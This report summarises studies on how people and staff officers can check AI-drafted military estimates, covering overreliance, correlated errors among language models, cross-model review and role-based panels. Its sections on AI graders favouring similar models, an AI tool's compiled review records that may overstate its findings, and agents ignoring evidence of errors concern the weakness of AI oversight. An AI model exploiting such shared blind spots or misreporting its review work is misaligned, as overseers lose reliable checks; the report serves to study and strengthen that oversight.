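*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people reviewing cases in which a court may rule against a party that has not responded. The reviewers caught most of the AI's mistakes but accepted some on points that people working without it got right. Overall, the AI's correct recommendations helped them more than those mistakes hurt. Keeping AI drafts from checkers altogether would therefore deprive them of useful help.

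Working in a team doesn't stop people from misjudging AI advice. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), human teams answered quiz questions with advice from two AIs. When both AIs gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned a correct answer of their own more than 10 percent of the time. When one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt correct advice from the other 64.5 percent of the time. Teams that were better at answering questions were not reliably better at using the AIs, so a headquarters' strongest section may not be its best judge of AI drafts.

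*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) argues that if AI output informs the scientists who review papers, their opinions could converge even though people still write the reviews. This is a prediction, not an experimental result, but the same mechanism would apply to six section chiefs reading one draft.

### Answering before seeing the draft

The obvious remedy is to have checkers write down their own answers before they see the AI's. Researchers count this among "cognitive forcing" techniques, which interrupt people before they accept an AI's answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a paper on how researchers measure reliance on AI, cites work on these techniques, including *To Trust or to Think*, which states in its subtitle that they can reduce overreliance. The quiz teams also had their own answers before they took advice, and usually kept the correct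 ones. But measuring how much that helped would require comparing them with teams that saw the AIs' answers first.

In a staff, the checking officer would receive a question instead of a drafted claim, such as "When do the fuel trucks arrive?" instead of "The fuel trucks arrive at 1200." The officer would write down a time and the reports that support it before seeing the draft. If a section saved its running estimate before anyone ran the model, the officer may already have an answer on record.

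The added time is harder to estimate. In the nurses' simulation, an independent double-check took about five minutes longer per set of medications than a single check, but that includes the work of adding a second person. As a rough guess, a staff officer might take five minutes to check a drafted claim and eight to answer the question from scratch. Answering from scratch would then take 16 person-hours instead of ten for an order with 120 claims, and few brigades could spare that time. Doing so only for the 20 claims that matter most to the plan would add one hour. Having a second officer answer those 20 questions separately would add another two hours and 40 minutes of work, but the check would take no longer if both officers worked at the same time.

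Someone who has read the draft still has to write the questions, and can easily reveal the draft's answers in them. Asking "Will the trucks arrive by noon?" is hardly better than showing the officer the claim. "How long will the trucks take to cross the bridge and reach the refueling point?" hides the arrival time but assumes the bridge will hold. It is safer to give the officer only the cargo, the starting point and the destination, and let them find the route.

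## How often language models share errors, and whether a second model helps

Officers who read the same draft can end up accepting the same wrong figure. A headquarters might instead have a second language model check the first one's draft in minutes. This check is less useful the more often the two models make the same mistakes. Researchers have measured how often models share errors on exam questions, forecasts and short texts, but apparently never on military estimates.

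### Wrong in the same way

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer, using data from two public leaderboards, which rank models by test scores. On one, Helm, 71 models each answered 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the 33 percent expected if they chose among the three wrong options at random. On the other leaderboard, which had 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent expected by chance.

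Some matching above chance is expected, because exam writers include tempting wrong options that attract people too. The differences among models are more informative. Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. Its measure of similarity removes the agreement expected from accuracy alone. For example, two unrelated models that are each right 90 percent of the time will agree on at least 81 percent of questions.

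Goel and colleagues also had nine models grade other models' answers without an answer key. The graders gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for the graded models' accuracy. One large Qwen model marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a Llama model's, although the small Qwen model had scored 41 percent on a multiple-choice version of the test and the Llama model 51 percent. A reviewing model may likewise miss a mistake in a drafted estimate because it would have made the same one.

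Forecasts are closer to what an intelligence section writes. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions that have since been resolved. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. All three also overestimated how likely events were, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, so all three could overestimate the chance of an enemy attack.

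The 0.77 is not comparable with the other correlations in this section because Spiro defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Two forecasters who always answered "50 percent" would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any beliefs. Some of the 0.77 therefore comes from events that were hard to predict. Still, Spiro cites earlier research that put the correlation between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3.

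Spiro also tested whether the models' errors had spread to people. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 179 questions were open both before and after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved toward the models' answers, but mainly because both were closer to the eventual outcome. After accounting for that, Spiro found no significant effect of the models. The test had only about a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, so it is weak evidence that the errors did not spread. The site's crowd was also much more accurate than any of the three models, and had less reason to copy them than a captain working outside their own field would.

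The errors the crowd made before ChatGPT existed resembled the models' errors across five topics. Spiro infers that the models learned human biases from their training data. Five topics are too few to establish this, but if Spiro is right, an officer can make the same error as a model without having seen its draft.

### Nine checkers worth two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave 1,000 pairs of short texts to nine models from seven families (a family is a line of related models, usually from one company). The models judged whether the first text supported the second, contradicted it or left it open, which is much like checking a drafted claim against a report. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39.

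A standard formula from survey research converts this into a number of independent checkers. If *k* checkers have an average error correlation of *r*, they are equivalent to *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent ones. For nine checkers at 0.39, that is 9 / 4.1, or about 2.2. Adding more checkers cannot raise the number above 1/*r*, which is about 2.6 at this correlation. At the same correlation, six staff sections that consulted six different models would get about two independent opinions.

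The majority vote of the nine models was right on 72.0 percent of the pairs, and the best single model was right on 71.8 percent. In a simulation where the same models erred independently, the majority was right about 94 percent of the time. All nine agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1 percent of those, whereas models with independent errors would have been wrong on about 0.02 percent.

People did better by this measure. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the set of texts. By the same formula, their errors had a correlation of only about 0.08 to 0.16. But the comparison favors people, because the correct answer was defined as the one most of 100 annotators had chosen, so an error shared by most of them was counted as correct.

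Neither rewording the prompt nor reversing the order of the possible answers made the models more independent. Asking them to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a project on labeling products for online shops, 21 combinations of models and prompts were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, and adding a new prompt helped little compared with adding a new model family.

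Running the same model again adds even less. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on four kinds of checking, including whether evidence supports a claim and whether a program works. Repeated runs of one model made nearly identical errors, and taking the majority of three runs barely helped.

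Li and Hai report a correlation of about 0.6 between models from different families. They estimate the correlation between the hidden scores behind the yes-or-no votes, which gives higher numbers than correlating the votes themselves. For two checkers that each accept 10 percent of false claims, a hidden correlation of 0.6 corresponds to about 0.3 on Kohli's scale, so the two results roughly agree.

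### How many false claims get past both checkers

Two checkers rarely have the same error rate. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses a formula for shared errors that follows from the definition of correlation and also covers checkers whose error rates differ.

Take only the false claims. Let *E*₁ be 1 when the first checker accepts one and 0 when it rejects it, and define *E*₂ the same way for the second checker. Their averages are the error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂. The product *E*₁*E*₂ is 1 only when both accept, so its average is the shared-error rate *S*. The covariance of *E*₁ and *E*₂ is *S* − *p*₁*p*₂. The correlation *r* is this covariance divided by the two standard deviations, which are √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) and √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)). Rearranging gives:

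*S* = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from making the same mistakes.

| First checker accepts | Second checker accepts | Error correlation | Both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0 | 1.0% |
| 10% | 10% | 0.26 | 3.3% |
| 10% | 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |
| 10% | 10% | 1 | 10.0% |
| 10% | 5% | 0.36 | 2.9% |
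| 10% | 15% | 0.26 | 4.3% |

Suppose a headquarters has two checkers whose errors have a correlation of 0.36. Replacing the second with an equally accurate but less similar model lowers the rate of shared errors from 4.2 percent to 3.3 percent. Replacing it with a model that is just as similar but makes half as many errors lowers the rate to 2.9 percent. A less similar model that makes 50 percent more errors than the original second checker raises the rate to 4.3 percent, which is slightly worse than keeping the original.

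The trend toward more similar errors could make a second model less useful as a check, even as drafts improve. Suppose both models' error rates fall from 10 percent to 5 percent while the correlation between their errors rises from 0.36 to 0.6. By the formula, the rate of shared errors falls from 4.2 percent to 3.1 percent, but the second model now misses 62 percent of the first one's errors instead of 42 percent.

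### Choosing a model from another family

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families on five sets of claims. To compare families, they used the models' internal activity instead of their written answers, training simple classifiers, called probes, to detect whether a model treated a claim as true. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent of false claims. With another type of probe, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but shared errors rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

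The correlation mattered so little because about half of the shared errors were due to chance. The models made so many errors that they would often have erred together even if their mistakes had been unrelated. Shared errors ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent across individual pairs, a far larger difference than the one between families. Disagreement between two models exposed only about 40 percent of the more accurate model's errors.

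Other studies also find only a modest difference between families:

| Source | Correlation within a family | Correlation across families |
|---|---|---|
| *SynthAVE* | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Kohli | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, first type of probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |

In each of Kohli's three most similar pairs, the two models came from different companies, and Claude and Gemini were the most similar pair. A staff choosing among ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok therefore cannot assume that any two of them make a good pair for checking.

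A staff could measure how often two models share errors by testing them on claims from past exercises. Suppose a staff college collects 50 false claims that instructors have already corrected. One model accepts ten of them and another accepts eight, including five that the first also accepted. If their errors were unrelated, they would share 1.6 on average. The correlation between their errors is about 0.46, and the pair together misses 10 percent of the false claims. Fifty claims give only a rough estimate, but they are enough to identify a pair that accepts nearly the same ones. The test should also include true claims, because otherwise a model that rejects everything would get a perfect score.

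### What contradictions reveal and agreement hides

Staffs can also find some errors without knowing the right answer. If the sustainment draft routes loaded fuel trucks over a bridge that the engineer draft lists as closed to them, at least one draft is wrong.

Gorbett and colleagues use the same idea to test models. They pair each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one of the two is true, and ask each model about both separately. A model that labels both claims true has contradicted itself. If two models do this on the same pair, they certainly share an error, and a checker can tell this without looking up which claim is true.

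Suppose the bridge cannot bear the trucks:

| First model accepts | Second model accepts | What the staff can see |
|---|---|---|
| "It will bear them" | "It will not bear them" | A disagreement, which someone can investigate |
| Both claims | Both claims | A shared error, revealed by the contradictions |
| "It will bear them" | "It will bear them" | Agreement that looks the same as agreement on the truth |

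Gorbett and colleagues give an example in which two models judge 100 pairs of claims, each with one true and one false claim, and both models accept the false claim in ten pairs. In six of those ten, both also accept the true claim and so contradict themselves. The test reveals these six shared errors and misses the other four. For real models' written answers, it revealed between 30 and 78 percent of shared errors, depending on the set of claims, after the researchers corrected for a tendency to say yes. A better model can answer so consistently that it passes the test easily while nearly all of its remaining errors stay hidden.

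Comparing staff estimates has the same limit. It can expose the error about the bridge if the engineers and the logistics officer use separate sources, but two drafts that take the crossing time from the same outdated order will give the same wrong time.

A headquarters could run the test on the 20 claims that matter most to its plan. Asking two models 40 questions each, with a new chat for every question, produces 80 answers, which software can collect quickly. Writing real opposites is harder. "The enemy is on the east bank" and "the enemy is on the west bank" can both be true. "The convoy arrives by noon" and "the convoy arrives after noon" are both false if it never arrives, so the second claim has to be "the convoy does not arrive by noon."

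Somebody must then act on what the test finds. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent AI systems. In 72 percent of them, evidence against the error had appeared before the failure, and in 88 percent of those cases no agent acted on it. These figures overstate how often agents ignore contradictions, because the sample excluded runs in which an agent used the evidence and succeeded. The figures also depend on a language model's classifications. Even so, it seems safer to send the list of contradictions to a named officer than to another agent.

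### A second review by the same model or another one

Most of these experiments gave the models ready-made claims to judge, but a reviewer of a draft first has to notice which claims are doubtful. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this with 30 texts in Korean: ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Claude Opus 4.6 apparently wrote all the texts, each of which contained five planted errors. Models produced 900 reviews under ten arrangements. The outside reviewers were OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5.

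Two reviews by the model that wrote the texts, each in a new session, found 64 of the 150 planted errors, or 42.7 percent. One review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 85, or 56.7 percent. The difference of 14 percentage points is statistically significant.

The mixed pair's advantage may only reflect that GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer. A single GPT-5.4 review found 64 errors, as many as the two same-model reviews together. On the 29 texts where Song could compare the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76. That difference of about 4 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

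| In the mixed pair | Planted errors |
|---|---|
| Both reviews found it | 35 |
| Only the same-model review found it | 21 |
| Only GPT-5.4 found it | 29 |
| Neither found it | 65 |

These counts imply a correlation of about 0.31 between the two reviewers' misses, close to the figures from the panels of judges. If their misses had been unrelated, the reviewers would have left about 54 errors unfound instead of 65.

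The weakest part of the experiment is its record of the same-model reviews. Song kept only files that the AI tool had compiled, not the model's raw output. For one run, 92 percent of the error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files, so Song excluded that run and calls the remaining records unverified. Three same-model runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the published comparison uses the best of them. Across other combinations of runs, mixed pairs found 45 to 57 percent of the errors and same-model pairs found 30 to 43 percent. The finding that mixed pairs catch more errors therefore seems more reliable than the estimate of how many more.

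The scoring has problems too. The program that checked whether a reviewer had found a planted error could give credit for naming the right line without identifying what was wrong. It also compared the reviews with Korean descriptions, which may have lowered the same-model reviewer's score because many of its reviews were in English.

A second model also creates work. In an average review, only about 29 percent of GPT-5.4's findings matched a planted error, compared with 32 percent for the same-model reviewer. Some of the other findings may have been real errors that nobody had planted, but a staff would have to check them to find out. If a review of an estimate produces 30 findings and each takes five minutes to check, the section spends two and a half hours checking them. *The More the Better?* (2026) points out that whether a review with more catches and more false alarms is better depends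 on how much harm missed errors and false alarms each do. When the whole plan depends on a claim, checking a few false alarms is a small burden.

Some false alarms occurred because the reviewer lacked knowledge. In 136 cases, an outside model flagged features or tools connected with the writing model as nonexistent. Similarly, a model that has never read about a newly formed battalion could report the battalion's designation as invented.

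The reviewer's capability again mattered at least as much as whether it was a different model from the drafter. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest outside model, found 20 percent of the planted errors in an average review, against 27 percent for the same-model reviewer in a new session. Similarly, in an experiment described in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a team of models did better when the stronger model checked the weaker one's plan, and worse when they swapped roles. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) adds that a reviewer below some level of competence changes nothing. A headquarters that uses its best model and a cheaper one is therefore better off drafting with the cheaper model and checking with the best one.

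### Four kinds of independence

Song lists four ways a reviewing model can be independent of the model that wrote the draft. Each has an equivalent among staff officers.

- **Context.** The reviewer has not seen the conversation that produced the draft. In a staff, this is an officer who was not at the map when the plans officer talked through the plan.
- **Time.** The reviewer has no memory of having reviewed the draft before. The equivalent is an officer who did not already approve this morning's version.
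- **Structure.** The reviewer does not work under the drafter. A lieutenant in the plans section who checks the plans officer's draft lacks this independence.
- **Model.** The reviewer is a different model. The closest human equivalent is an officer with different training and experience.

The experiment gives some idea of how much the first two matter. Song scored each arrangement on a scale that combines the share of planted errors found with the share of findings that were correct. The same model scored 28.6 percent in a new session and 27.1 percent in the original one, which is not a significant difference. A second review in the same session scored 21.7 percent, the only result significantly below that of a new session. So asking "are you sure?" in the same chat is probably a poor use of a staff's time.

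A human reviewer who is new to the work is also at a disadvantage, because they have no memory of the plan to compare with the draft. But a newcomer is more likely to ask why anyone expects the bridge to hold, so a staff benefits from having one reviewer who remembers the plan and one who is new to it.

None of the four gives the reviewer new evidence. A different model that runs in a new session and reports to no one still reads the same draft and documents.

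### Giving one model several roles

A staff with only one model might try to get different opinions by assigning it roles, just as some of the staff college's agents acted as separate sections. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) tested a similar approach by having three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat judge whether the evidence supported a claim, on 1,950 examples from six collections. One copy was a skeptic that looked for flaws, one was an advocate that accepted reasonable paraphrases and inferences, and one was a domain expert that checked entities, quantities and coverage. They judged separately, read one another's arguments and judged again.

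| Pair of roles | Error correlation, lowest and highest of six collections |
|---|---|
| Skeptic and advocate | 0.29 to 0.98 |
| Skeptic and domain expert | 0.41 to 0.87 |
| Advocate and domain expert | 0.67 to 0.93 |

On some collections, the skeptic's errors were about as independent of the advocate's as those of a model from a different family. The domain expert mostly repeated the advocate's errors. The discussion may have brought the roles closer together, but the results suggest that an instruction to disagree changes a model's errors more than a job title does. Telling one copy that it is the logistics officer and another that it is the engineer is more like giving them job titles than telling them to disagree.

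Ji then tried seven sets of rewritten instructions. The panel got the same 49 of 120 test items wrong under the original instructions and every rewrite. The best rewrite corrected seven items, all of which the panel had previously declined to answer. That rewrite made the panel more likely to answer but gave it no new information about the evidence.

Roles also made little difference in *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction* (Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues, 2026). Three models played 31 characters, including a literary critic, a fact checker and a taxi driver, and judged which of two stories was more like a third. Errors correlated at 0.39 among the specialist characters and 0.46 among the ordinary ones. But the specialists were also slightly less accurate, so two of them were both wrong on 16.4 percent of the items, compared with 17.3 percent for two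 ordinary characters. As with model families, the lower correlation reduced shared errors by less than one percentage point.

Copies of a model given different roles can produce text that varies more than their errors do. Eze (2026), in *Beyond Self-Critique*, gave copies of one model opposing instructions for checking research claims. Their arguments were less alike than those of copies with matching instructions, and they marked 22 percent of claims as contested, compared with 15 percent. But the share of unsupported claims was not significantly lower than with a single critic. Eze did not measure whether the copies made different errors. A commander who reads an argument between two copies of a model could easily overestimate how thoroughly the copies have tested the plan.

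Dividing the work by role may be more useful than dividing it by model. *QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes and checks mathematical proofs. In early versions, the same model checked its own proofs in separate calls and often missed subtle flaws. A single checker told to look at everything also missed important problems. In the later system, one stage checks matters such as citations and whether the proof addresses the original problem, and another checks the argument step by step. When GPT-5.5 did both the writing and the checking, the system accepted 17 of 214 attempted proofs, and human experts upheld all 17.

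So a model can check its own work well under some conditions. Seventeen successes are still compatible with an error rate of up to about 16 percent among accepted proofs, and a strict checker may also have rejected correct ones. Mathematics is an unusually favorable case, because nearly everything needed to check a proof is on the page or in published work. A model could check the arithmetic in a march table in the same way, but it could not tell from the table whether a bridge on the route was down.
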